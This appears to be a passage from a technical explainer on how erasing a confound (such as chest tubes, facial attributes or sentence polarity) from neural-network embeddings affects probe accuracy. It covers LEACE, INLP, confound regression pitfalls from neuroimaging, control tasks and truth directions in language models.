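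The shortcut can't explain the whole result, though, because it doesn't help rank pairs in which neither image shows a tube, and these make up 60 percent of all pairs. He and colleagues report results on tube-free pairs only for the linear probe, which reached an AUROC of 0.81. To reach 0.897 overall, the MLP would have needed at least 0.83 on those pairs, even if it had ranked all the others perfectly. Much of the pneumothorax signal was therefore still in the embeddings, in a form that a linear probe could not fully use.

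### How well Corollary 1 predicted the loss

He and colleagues compared two predictions from Corollary 1 with the measured loss on cross-group pairs. One uses the accuracies within each confound group after the erasure, which tests the formula itself, and the other is the forecast from the accuracies before it. They did this for RAD-DINO and two other networks, the general-purpose image model DINOv2 and the biomedical model BiomedCLIP:

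| Network | Total linear loss | Measured cross-group loss | Predicted, accuracies after erasure | Predicted, accuracies before erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.176 | 0.128 | 0.153 | 0.146 |
| DINOv2 | 0.169 | 0.115 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.170 | 0.110 | 0.148 | 0.139 |

The formula overestimated the loss every time, as it did in the small-sample simulation. He and colleagues fitted each eraser on about 11,000 images, judging by the proportions of their data split, or only 14 per dimension. The erased RAD-DINO probe still ranked images with a tube slightly above the others (AUROC 0.569). Adding the remaining difference between the group averages to the formula reduced its error for RAD-DINO from 0.025 to 0.002.

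### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

The chest data provide only one value of β. To cover a range, He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". Any two attributes can serve as the target and the confound. They chose 100 pairs before the main experiment and kept the 85 that had enough images of every combination of the two attributes. They embedded about 160,000 photographs with four general-purpose networks (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE), and no person appeared in both the training and test data.

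Most of these 85 pairs are weakly correlated. |β| is below about 0.026 for the lowest third of the pairs and between 0.026 and 0.11 for the middle third. It averages 0.23 for the top third, and only four pairs exceed 0.3. The strongest correlation is between smiling and high cheekbones, at 0.68.

Losses were correspondingly small. Across all pairs, the linear probe's AUROC fell by an average of 0.011 to 0.014 through cross-group pairs, depending on the network, which was 76 to 80 percent of its total loss. The cross-group loss averaged 0.031 to 0.039 in the top third but only about 0.001 to 0.002 in the other two thirds, so the top third accounted for roughly nine tenths of it. In the lowest third, less than half of the small total loss came from cross-group pairs, as expected when there is almost no correlation to cancel. MLP probes lost 0.003 or less through cross-group pairs even in the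 top third.

Corollary 1 was more accurate here than on the radiographs. Using accuracies measured after erasure, it had an average error of 0.002 to 0.003 and explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in loss across pairs. Using accuracies measured before erasure, it had an average error of about 0.003 and explained 92 to 96 percent. One likely reason is that each eraser was fitted on about 120 images per dimension, so the group averages stayed closer to equal on new photographs.

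A regression that predicted the loss from the size of β alone had an average error of 0.014, about as bad as predicting no loss. The corollary does better because it also accounts for how well the probe separates the target and how common each kind of pair is. But the high percentages mostly reflect the few pairs with a substantial loss. The formula applies only to linear probes, since it strongly overestimated the losses of the MLPs.

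### Brain imaging and scores below chance

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem for longer. In decoding analyses, they train a classifier to predict a stimulus, a mental state or a trait from brain scans, and they worry that it relies on a confound instead, such as head movement. Their usual remedy is confound regression. For each voxel (a small cube of the scan), they fit a line that predicts its value from the confound, then subtract the prediction. With a binary confound, this means subtracting each group's average.

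Confound regression and LEACE both leave the data uncorrelated with the confound. LEACE deletes a direction, while confound regression shifts each item by an amount that depends on its confound label. In the additive model of the previous section, the shift for items with Z=1 is b + βa. Subtracting it removes the confound's effect b and preserves the full target separation within each group, but it also moves those items by βa against the target direction. In the worked example with β = 0.8, a linear probe would reach an AUROC of 0.67 on the correlated data after confound regression, compared with 0.64 after LEACE.

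In practice too, removing a confound lowers decoding performance less when the correlation is weak. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) describes a study in which Kostro and colleagues detected Huntington's disease from brain scans made at several sites. Controlling for the scanner site substantially lowered their accuracy, but only when site and disease were correlated. In *Widespread, perception-related information in the human brain scales with levels of consciousness*, head motion had little correlation with a decoder's output, and removing it lowered the AUROC by less than 0.05.

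Snoek and colleagues predicted sex from the brain scans of 122 women and 95 men, with brain size as the confound. Men have larger brains on average, and sex and brain size were strongly correlated, at about 0.6. Brain size alone predicted sex with an F1 score of about 0.8, where chance is 0.5. F1 combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. They therefore expected confound regression to lower the score for predicting sex from the scans, but not below chance.

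When brain size was regressed out of the whole dataset before it was split into training and test data, the classifier did significantly worse than chance in every white matter analysis and some grey matter analyses. A lack of signal can't explain this, because a classifier with no information should score at chance.

This happened because the confound was regressed out before the data were split into training and test sets. Suppose the confound coincides with the target, so that the regression gives men and women the same overall average on every voxel. If men happen to average slightly higher than women on a voxel in the training data, they must average slightly lower in the test data. A classifier that learns to associate higher values with men will then tend to misclassify the test data. With a weaker correlation, the regression constrains the averages less but still pushes them in this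 direction.

Snoek and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with pure noise, where accuracy should be 50 percent. Accuracy fell as they increased the correlation between target and confound or the number of features. With 1,000 features and a confound identical to the target, accuracy was zero.

The fix is to estimate the regression on the training data alone and apply the same coefficients to the test data. With this change, accuracy on the noise returned to 50 percent, and the classifier again predicted sex better than chance, though less well than before confound control. The same precaution applies when fitting an eraser for a probe, and He and colleagues kept the test patients out of the fit.

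This error may have affected earlier research. Todd and colleagues decoded which of two rules people were following, but could no longer do so after regressing out reaction time across the whole dataset. Woolgar and colleagues later controlled for reaction time while estimating brain activity, and found widespread decoding. Snoek and colleagues suggest that the order of the steps could explain Todd's negative result, though they did not reanalyze those data.

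Dropping data to balance the groups caused a different error. Snoek and colleagues removed people until brain size and sex no longer correlated significantly, which left 117 of the 217 people for the grey-matter analysis. Accuracy often went up despite the much smaller sample. The people they dropped were harder to classify than those they kept, so balancing made the task easier and the accuracy no longer applied to the original population. *The same analysis approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) warns more generally that experimental designs from traditional statistics can produce inflated or below-chance accuracies when researchers combine them with cross-validation, the repeated splitting of data into training and test sets.

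### When removing a confound adds it back

Confound regression can also make a score too high, even when researchers fit it on the training data alone. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (*Confound-leakage*, 2023) predicted attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 speech features in 126 people. A random forest (a nonlinear model that combines many decision trees) had an AUROC of 0.71. After confound regression for age, sex, education and a depression score, the AUROC rose to 0.86.

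Removing a confound can reveal a signal it had masked. To test for this, they shuffled each speech feature across people, which destroys any relation to ADHD, and then regressed out the depression score. The random forest still reached 0.84. Since the shuffled features contained no information about ADHD, the regression must have added it. Depression and ADHD had a correlation of 0.61 in these data, so information about depression was enough to predict ADHD well.

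Removing a confound can leak the target through a feature with only two values. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.50 in people with depression and 0.52 in people without. Subtracting each group's average leaves −0.50 or 0.50 in people with depression and −0.52 or 0.48 in the others. A decision tree can then use these small differences to identify each person's group. The speech features were continuous, and Hamdan and colleagues attribute the leak there to features that were not normally distributed. The linear model they tested did not gain from the leak. In their most extreme test, with the target itself as the confound, logistic regression lost accuracy on ten standard datasets, while random forests improved on seven of them.

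LEACE can't add information in this way, because it applies the same map to every item without using the item's own confound label. Such a leak therefore can't explain the MLP's result on the erased radiographs. He and colleagues also found that confound regression on the RAD-DINO embeddings made tubes easier to detect. For an MLP given the diagnosis, the AUROC among images with the same diagnosis rose from 0.877 on the original embeddings to 0.944.

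Better predictions after confound regression are a reason to check for leakage. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports that predictions of cognitive test scores improved slightly after age, sex and education were removed. The researchers suspect leakage because they used many features and all three confounds correlated strongly with the test scores.

### What natural data leave open

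With natural data, an experimenter can't change β while keeping everything else the same. Smiling raises the cheeks, for example, so the most strongly correlated CelebA pair probably also has overlapping directions in the networks. Its loss could come from the correlation, the overlap or both. He and colleagues also kept a pair only if each test set had at least 100 images of every combination, and strong correlations tend to make some combinations rare. The results therefore provide little evidence about facial attributes with a β as high as that of the chest tubes.

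Rare combinations also make it hard to see what a probe has learned. A healthy lung with a chest tube is the best test of whether a pneumothorax probe relies on the tube, but only 170 of the 19,237 radiographs show this combination, with 34 in each test set. These images appear in about 1 percent of the pairs used to compute the overall AUROC, so a probe could misjudge all of them and its AUROC would barely change.

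The effect of label errors depends on whether they are random. If annotators flip a share e of the confound labels at random, the covariance between the activations and the labels shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e but keeps its direction, so with enough data the eraser deletes the same direction as it would with correct labels. Random errors in the target labels shrink the amount by which a given probe's AUROC exceeds chance, and they do so by the same factor before and after erasure. The loss from erasure therefore looks smaller, but the retained fraction doesn't change.

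Errors that depend on the other label are worse. Suppose annotators are more likely to record a tube when they see a pneumothorax, whether or not a tube is there. The recorded confound then partly measures the target, and the eraser deletes more of the pneumothorax direction than the true correlation would require. This is less likely with the chest data's expert outlines than with labels taken from written reports, which is partly why He and colleagues chose the dataset. But an expert who sees a chest tube may look harder for a pneumothorax, and the AUROCs alone can't show how often that happened.

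## Control tests and measures of the accuracy that remains

Dividing the pneumothorax probe's loss of accuracy into a lost shortcut and collateral loss required an assumption about treated patients. Control tests can replace some of these assumptions. Each test rules out a particular explanation for a fall in accuracy, but several popular tests cannot distinguish a lost shortcut from collateral loss.

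### What control tasks test

The best-known control for probes, which involves no erasure, comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe reads a property from the activations or learns the task itself. They built control tasks by giving every word type a random label. In the control for part-of-speech tagging, every occurrence of "dog" might be labeled an adverb. A probe can predict these labels only by recognizing the word and memorizing its label. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

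On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe tagged 97.2 percent of words correctly and scored 71.2 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units tagged 97.3 percent correctly but scored 92.8 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP can memorize almost any labels, so we can learn little about ELMo from its slightly higher tagging accuracy. Cutting the MLP to 10 hidden units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered tagging accuracy by only 0.1 points.

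Later work questioned the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for a control task simply memorizes labels, whereas real tagging depends on context ("love" can be a noun or a verb). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads a property through a prompt. The method scored 74.48 percent on a control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that accuracy on random labels can come only from the probe.

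A probe that detects only a confound can still have high selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes as a sign that the activations encode the target. In the 80/20 dataset, a probe that detects only the word "not" is right about truth 80 percent of the time. On a control task that gives every city a random label, it is right 50 percent of the time, because it can't tell Paris from Tokyo. Its selectivity is therefore 30 points, all from the shortcut. If selectivity then falls to zero after an erasure, the experimenter still doesn't know whether the erasure removed information about truth or about polarity.

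Control tasks can account for the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching a hidden state (copying it into another run of the model) would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states early in the chain of reasoning, so position is a confound. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks every other link. The real probes outperformed this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

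The equivalent for a truth probe is to shuffle the truth labels within each polarity. In the worked example with β = 0.8, a probe trained on the shuffled labels scores 0.86 before erasure, because polarity alone predicts them well. The real probe scores 0.96, for a selectivity of 0.10. After erasure, a linear probe can't use polarity, so the control falls to 0.50, while the real probe falls to 0.64. Selectivity rises to 0.14 even though the erasure deleted part of the truth signal. This control can show that a probe detects something besides the confound, but it can't measure how much of the target an erasure removed.

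### Erasures for comparison

A control erasure edits the activations in the same way as the real one but deletes something else. The simplest version deletes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, which tests whether any deletion of that size would do the same damage. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this control in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions. They deleted grammatical properties with INLP and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any deletion, BERT predicted it about 94 percent of the time.

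| Erased property | Directions deleted | Accuracy after random deletion | Accuracy after INLP | Accuracy after INLP, label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% | 97.3% |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |

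Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, but deleting 738 random directions lowered it nearly as much, since only 30 dimensions are left. Without this control, grammatical relations would look like the most important property here. The evidence of importance is clearest for the two part-of-speech properties, where INLP lowered accuracy far more than random deletion did.

The last column comes from a different control, in which Elazar and colleagues gave the network the erased label as an extra input and retrained its final layers. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can explain the damage. Accuracy did not recover for grammatical relations, and they conclude that INLP had removed unrelated features too. Comparing the result with the original accuracy understates the damage, because the extra input and retraining added 3 to 4 points even without an erasure. Against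 the resulting baseline of about 97 or 98 percent, accuracy on fine part of speech did not fully recover either.

For a truth probe, the same test would add each statement's polarity as an input to the refitted probe. In the worked example, the probe can then undo the offset between the polarity groups but not the reduction in separation from 2 to 1.56. It can also use polarity as a shortcut again, so the result is informative only if the experimenter measures accuracy separately for each polarity.

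Deleting a random direction is a weak control when the eraser deletes only one direction, as LEACE does for a binary confound. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction contains on average 1/4,096 of the target direction's squared length, so deleting almost any meaningful direction does more damage. A fairer control deletes a random direction along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the erased one. Jiang used random directions whose variance was within 20 percent of the probe direction's. Deleting them never removed more than 0.4 percent of a network's accuracy above chance, so the amount of variance deleted does not explain the larger losses from deleting probe directions.

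Another control is to shuffle the confound labels before fitting the eraser. The procedure and activations stay the same, but the labels no longer have any relation to polarity or truth. LEACE then deletes a direction made of sampling noise, which should barely lower a refitted probe's accuracy when there are thousands of dimensions. A substantial drop would suggest a fault in the pipeline or an eraser that overfits. INLP would normally stop immediately on shuffled labels, so the experimenter has to force it to run for as many rounds as it did on the real ones.

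Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, used both random directions and directions from shuffled-label probes as controls for steering, which adds a direction to the activations instead of deleting one. They matched the layer, the token position and the size of the edit, and an erasure control needs the same matching. He and colleagues used shuffled labels to measure how far above 0.5 the AUROC for a confound could rise by chance among items with the same target label, and set margins of 0.08 for the radiographs and 0.02 for CelebA.

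Shuffling polarity only among statements with the same truth value amounts to erasing a confound that the network doesn't represent, so with enough data a refitted linear probe falls to chance. This shuffle is therefore not a better control, even though it preserves β.

Erasing an unrelated concept tests whether target accuracy falls whenever an eraser deletes a concept the network represents strongly, which random directions and shuffled labels can't test. The unrelated concept should be uncorrelated with the target and about as easy to detect as the confound. The weakly correlated CelebA pairs in effect provide this comparison, and erasing those attributes lowered the target probes' accuracy very little.

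*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) combined several of these controls. It used LEACE to erase three concepts from each of BERT's 12 layers, compared the effects with random erasures of matched variance, and checked on five tasks whether the effects were specific to the erased concept. Eight of 11 checks succeeded. In one of the three failures, BERT started at 96.3 percent accuracy on predicting words such as "not", which left no room to detect a drop. In another, erasing negation lowered accuracy on natural language inference (judging how one sentence bears on another) from 59 to 45.7 percent at layer 6, but improved the result on average across the deeper layers. The study attributes the improvement to the removal of misleading similarities that negation had produced between sentences, and such gains can cancel a loss at another layer when results are averaged.

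Even if erasing polarity lowers probe accuracy more than all of these controls (random directions, shuffled labels and an unrelated concept), the extra drop could still come either from the probe losing a shortcut or from the erasure also removing part of the target concept.

### Why the probe must be refitted

A probe trained before an erasure can fail afterward even when the target is still easy to read. Jiang measured how often this happens with the simplest possible erasure, which removes a single probe's direction. Jiang trained five kinds of small network, including transformers and LSTMs, on three tasks: tracking whether a string has an odd number of ones, combining permutations of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Four training runs for each combination gave 60 networks. In each network, Jiang fitted a linear probe for the current answer, projected out its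 direction, and fitted a new probe on what remained.

The new probe's accuracy after the deletion almost always matched the old probe's accuracy before it. In a transformer trained on brackets, both were 1.000. In one layer of Mamba, a recurrent network, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988 on the odd-or-even task. In 58 of the 60 networks, accuracy changed by at most 0.02 on a scale where chance is zero. But on the bracket task, the same deletion reduced the networks' own accuracy by close to a third. So a failure of the old probe or damage to the network doesn't show that the information is gone.

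Jiang then ran INLP on the same networks. INLP had to remove dozens of directions to bring a new probe down to chance, and in many of the networks it had not succeeded after removing 100 of the 128. On brackets, deleting 100 random directions removed 59 percent of the transformer's accuracy above chance, so a comparison at 100 directions would have been hard to interpret. The contrast was much clearer at 32 directions, where INLP removed 83 percent of that accuracy and random deletion removed 4 percent.

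Deleting a single direction can remove all linear information about a label. In Jiang's minimal example, h = (y, y), deleting the coordinate that the old probe reads leaves the second copy of the label. But the averages for y = 0 and y = 1 differ by (1, 1), and mean projection deletes that diagonal, which sets both coordinates to zero. An eraser that equalizes group averages removes every linear copy. This is why LEACE could lower the performance of a refitted pneumothorax probe by deleting only one of 768 dimensions, while Jiang's probes recovered.

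A fair refit also requires choosing the penalty strength again. Erasers leave the activations on different scales, so a penalty that suited the original activations may be too strong afterward, and the resulting drop in accuracy could be mistaken for a loss of signal.

### Test data that expose a shortcut

Before blaming an erasure for a loss, the experimenter can check whether the original probe used the confound. If the original linear pneumothorax probe's score had depended on tubes only through the diagnosis, it would have detected them with an AUROC of 0.81, by the same calculation applied to the MLP. He and colleagues measured 0.909. Even the diagnosis itself would give only 0.886, so the probe also picked up the tube or something that accompanies it.

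A probe gains no advantage from such a shortcut on a balanced test set. If the existing data include all four combinations of truth and polarity, the experimenter can get the same result without collecting more by computing the AUROC for each kind of true-false pair, grouped by the polarity of its two statements, and averaging the four values with equal weights. This changes only the test, so the collateral loss caused by fitting the eraser and the probe on correlated data remains.

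Giving rare combinations as much weight as common ones makes the estimate noisier. Each test set of radiographs had about 250 images with both a tube and a pneumothorax, but only 34 with a tube alone. For an AUROC of 0.8 between those two groups, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.03, so a small collateral loss could easily go undetected.

Measuring accuracy within each confound group is a stricter test. If every statement in the comparison is negated, detecting negation can't help the probe, so any drop in accuracy can't come from losing that shortcut. On radiographs without a tube, the linear probe kept 80 percent of its above-chance AUROC, compared with 57 percent overall. Some of the lost 20 percent could still be harmless if the erased direction also contained another cue the probe should not use, such as signs of surgery.

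The baseline for this comparison should also come from a probe trained within one group or on balanced data. In the worked example, the original probe was trained on correlated data, so it puts some weight on polarity, which adds noise when polarity doesn't vary. It scores 0.89 within each polarity, while a probe that reads only truth scores 0.92. After erasure the score is 0.87. Using the original probe as the baseline would therefore understate the loss as 0.02 instead of 0.05.

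Within-group accuracy does not measure the offset between groups, because the offset shifts all the scores in a group together. A probe can rank statements well within each polarity and still classify them poorly with a single cut-off for both. The experimenter therefore needs both the balanced and the within-group results.

A nonlinear probe can check for signal that a linear probe can't use, as on the radiographs, but the experimenter should measure its accuracy within each confound group, where recovering the shortcut doesn't help. Hewitt and Liang's control task is also most useful for nonlinear probes. An MLP that scores far above chance on random labels may get part of its accuracy from memorization, and a smaller hidden layer or stronger penalty reduces that risk.

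Finally, as with confound regression, the eraser must not be fitted on the test items. He and colleagues also divided the people in each training set into two parts. They used one part to fit the eraser and train the target probes, and the other to train the probes that checked whether the confound remained. On the photographs used to fit LEACE, a linear probe for the erased attribute scored exactly 0.5 every time, as the mathematics guarantees. On photographs of new people, linear probes scored between 0.538 and 0.554 and MLPs between 0.863 and 0.903, averaged over the attribute pairs. A score of 0.5 on the fitting data is therefore no evidence that the erasure works on other data.

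### The retained fraction

The retained fraction (accuracy or AUROC above chance after erasure, divided by the same quantity before it) condenses a comparison into one number, but that number depends heavily on the test data and the baseline. The table below applies it to the worked example, where the eraser and the refitted probe are the same in every row:

| Baseline probe | Test data | AUROC before | AUROC after | Retained fraction |
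|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses truth and polarity | Correlated | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Uses truth only | Correlated | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Uses truth only | Balanced | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Uses truth only | Within one polarity | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Uses truth and polarity | Balanced | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The same erasure could thus appear to keep 31 percent of the signal or 90 percent, depending on the baseline. Relying on polarity raises the baseline probe's accuracy on correlated data, which makes the loss look larger, and lowers it on balanced data, which makes the loss look smaller. The truth-only baseline avoids both errors.

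A weak target makes the inflated baseline much more misleading. Suppose that truth has a length of 0.5 instead of 2 and that the experimenter fits the eraser on balanced data, so it deletes polarity and leaves truth intact. Before erasure, a probe trained on the correlated data scores 0.85, nearly all of it from polarity. The refitted probe scores 0.64, which gives a retained fraction of 0.39. A truth-only probe would also have scored 0.64 before erasure, so against that baseline the retained fraction is 1 and the collateral loss is zero.

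The retained fraction can fail to reflect a loss of separation when the baseline AUROC is near 1. If true and false statements are 20 standard deviations apart, halving that distance leaves the AUROC within each polarity at almost exactly 1, so the retained fraction is also about 1. Reporting the separation in standard deviations would show the loss. When the baseline is close to chance, the fraction's denominator is small, and sampling error can push the result above 1 or below 0.

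### Testing a probe that never used the confound

The truth-only baseline is easy to specify in a worked example, but with real activations it has to be trained. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier only on items with the same value of the confound, so that the confound could not help. They then applied INLP to this clean classifier. Since the classifier did not use the confound, a harmless erasure should have left its predictions unchanged.

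On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the target was whether one sentence contradicts the other, and the confound was the presence of negation words. INLP reduced the clean classifier to guessing at every nonzero correlation Kumar and colleagues tested, but not when the target and confound were uncorrelated. On two collections of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the confound, accuracy ended below 60 percent. The loss of shortcuts can't explain these results. But Kumar and colleagues kept the classifier frozen, so some of the accuracy may have been lost because the signal moved, and refitting the classifier could have recovered it.

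They also propose a spuriousness score for the final classifier. It uses the minority group, the items that go against the correlation, because a classifier that relies on the confound tends to get these wrong:

spuriousness = |1 − (minority accuracy of the classifier) / (minority accuracy of a clean classifier)|

In a synthetic dataset, Kumar and colleagues could change the confound in the text and measure how much the prediction changed. The spuriousness score correlated at 0.83 with this direct measure. The direct measure also revealed a danger in stopping INLP early. When the two labels agreed for 80 percent of items, the erasure had made a previously clean classifier rely on the confound by the time accuracy began to fall, and changing the confound then moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

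The spuriousness score is less informative about collateral loss. In the worked example, the minority consists of true affirmative and false negated statements. A clean probe with its cut-off halfway between true and false classifies 84 percent of them correctly. The original probe, which uses polarity, classifies 64 percent correctly, giving a spuriousness of 0.24. After erasure, the refitted probe reaches 92 percent because the offset now favors these statements, and spuriousness falls to 0.09. Because the score is an absolute value, it doesn't show that the reliance on polarity has reversed. It also doesn't measure accuracy on the majority, which falls from 91 to 56 percent.

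A probe that guesses at random would classify half of the minority examples correctly, which gives a spuriousness score of 0.41. It doesn't use polarity, but it looks worse than the original probe by this score. Anyone who sees a high score therefore has to check whether majority accuracy has collapsed as well.

Only 10 percent of the affirmative statements in these data are true, so a clean classifier trained on them would label too many statements false unless the experimenter also balanced the truth labels. Training on one confound group also assumes that the network represents the target the same way in the other group, which holds only partly for truth and polarity.

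### Completeness and selectivity

Measures of collateral damage need to be paired with a check that the confound is gone, because an erasure that does nothing causes no damage. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) define a measure of each kind. Completeness measures how thoroughly an edit transforms the concept it targets, and selectivity measures how little it affects other concepts. (This selectivity differs from Hewitt and Liang's.) The harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, called reliability, is low if either is low.

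Completeness and selectivity are both calculated from validation probes, which estimate the probability of each value of a concept. Suppose an edit is meant to remove polarity, and afterward the polarity probe gives "negated" a probability of 0.7. The ideal is 0.5 and the largest possible distance from it is 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. Suppose also that the truth probe gave "true" a probability of 0.9 before the edit and 0.6 after it. The largest possible change was 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, about 0.63.

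Canby and colleagues studied two concepts in BERT, the grammatical number of a sentence's subject and that of another noun nearby. They trained validation probes on different sentences from those used to fit the edits, and dropped sentences until the two concepts were independent in the probes' training data. A truth probe trained on data where truth and polarity are correlated might rely on polarity, and a clean removal of polarity would then look like damage to truth.

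They found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity, and no method was reliable at every layer. Methods that remove a concept, such as INLP, were far less reliable than methods that switch it to another value, for example from singular to plural. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) similarly judge erasers by how much of the concept remains and how "surgical" the edit is.

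Low selectivity in this sense does not prove collateral loss. Canby and colleagues train the validation probes on unedited activations and then keep them fixed, because they want to know what the existing network would read. In Jiang's example with two copies of a label, a validation probe that reads the first copy would lose much of its accuracy when that copy is erased, while a probe refitted to the edited activations would lose none. The refitted probe's accuracy is the relevant measure for an experimenter who plans to train a new probe.

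### Matching results to explanations

The table applies when the experimenter has fitted the eraser without the test items and has a baseline probe that doesn't use the confound. To tell the two sources of collateral loss apart, the experimenter can fit a second eraser on balanced data. If the loss disappears, correlation caused it, and if it remains, the directions probably overlap.

| Result after erasure | Likely explanation | What remains uncertain |
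|---|---|---|
| The old probe fails, but a refitted one recovers within each confound group | The target is still there, in a different place or on a different scale | Little, for the purpose of training a new probe |
| The original probe's score falls on correlated data, but the clean baseline's score survives refitting on balanced data and within groups | Lost shortcut | A loss smaller than the sampling error of the rarest combination |
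| Accuracy falls within each confound group | Collateral loss | Whether the erased direction also contained another unwanted cue |
| Accuracy holds within groups but falls for pairs that follow the correlation | An offset from guardedness | Whether separation also shrank but was too large for AUROC to show it |
| A linear probe falls and a nonlinear one does not, within each confound group | Signal remains that a linear probe can't fully use | How much of the nonlinear probe's accuracy is memorization |
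| A linear probe falls and a nonlinear one does not, with only the overall score available | Ambiguous | The nonlinear probe may have recovered the target, the shortcut or both |
| Random deletions of the same size do as much damage | General damage from the edit | Whether a smaller deletion would show a specific effect |
| The confound erasure does more damage than every control erasure | Ambiguous | The extra damage may be a lost shortcut or collateral loss |
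| A refitted linear probe falls to chance | Ambiguous | The original probe may have used only the shortcut, or the eraser may have deleted the target's direction; the clean baseline's score before erasure separates the two |
| All scores are close to 1 before and after | Ambiguous | There may be no loss, or a loss hidden by the ceiling |

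## Truth probes after polarity is erased

So far, truth and polarity have been an imaginary example. In real language models they are harder to separate, because part of the truth signal reverses when a statement contains "not". In a limited literature search, we found no experiment that erases polarity from a model's activations and reports a truth probe's accuracy before and after refitting. One may exist, but for now we have to rely on the geometry to predict what such an erasure would remove, and on experiments done for other purposes.

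### Two truth directions

Probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure with two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Apart from noise, they model an activation as

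x = μ + τt_G + τpt_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity. True and false statements therefore separate along t_G + t_P when they are affirmative and along t_G − t_P when they are negated.

The product τp is +1 for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". So t_P encodes whether the statement would be true without the "not". A model could compute this before it processes the negation, based on whether the city and the country belong together.

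A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements learns the direction t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe thus ranks negated statements correctly if t_G is longer and backwards if t_P is longer. If the two are equally long, it performs at chance on them.

Bürger and colleagues used six topics, including city locations, Spanish translations and chemical symbols, each with a negated version. They took activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, learned the directions t_G and t_P by least squares, and tested them on a topic they had left out. t_G had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

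They also checked whether two directions were enough. They centred each dataset's activations, averaged them separately for true and false statements, and looked for the directions in which these averages varied most. The top two explained more than 60 percent of the variance and nearly coincided with t_G and t_P (cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97). The same two directions explained only about 10 percent of the variance in the raw activations. Several other models gave similar results.

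True and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separated along t_G but not along t_P, so the size of the polarity-sensitive part depends on the kind of sentence as well as on the model.

### What each erasure removes

"Erasing polarity" can mean erasing the polarity label, so that no linear classifier can tell negated statements from affirmative ones, or erasing t_P, so that no linear classifier can predict τp. These operations remove different things, and what each removes depends on the mix of statements.

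Let b be the step from the average affirmative to the average negated activation when half the statements of each polarity are true. As before, π₀ and π₁ are the shares of true statements among the affirmative and the negated ones. Substituting the two-direction model into the mean difference between the polarity groups gives the direction that an eraser of the polarity label deletes:

b + 2βt_G + 2(1 − π₀ − π₁)t_P

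The first two terms correspond to b + βa in the additive model, and the t_P term is an interaction, which vanishes only when π₀ and π₁ add up to 1. The same calculation for the label τp gives the last column below, up to a scale factor:

| Data used to fit the eraser | Erasing the polarity label deletes | Erasing the label τp deletes |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds equally common | b | t_P |
| 80% of affirmative and 20% of negated statements true | b − 1.2t_G | t_P |
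| 80% of both polarities true | b − 1.2t_P | t_P − 0.3b |
| 90% affirmative, half of each polarity true | b | t_P + 0.8t_G |
| Affirmative only | Nothing | t_G + t_P |

The 80/20 mix is harmful if the experimenter erases polarity, but not if they erase t_P. The reverse is true of a mostly affirmative dataset. If every statement is affirmative, polarity never varies, so erasing it removes nothing. But τp is then the same label as truth, so erasing τp deletes the entire truth direction for those statements.

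An experimenter who has both labels can avoid most of these mixtures by estimating t_G and t_P together and projecting out t_P, but this also requires statements of both polarities, because no method can separate the two directions using only affirmative statements.

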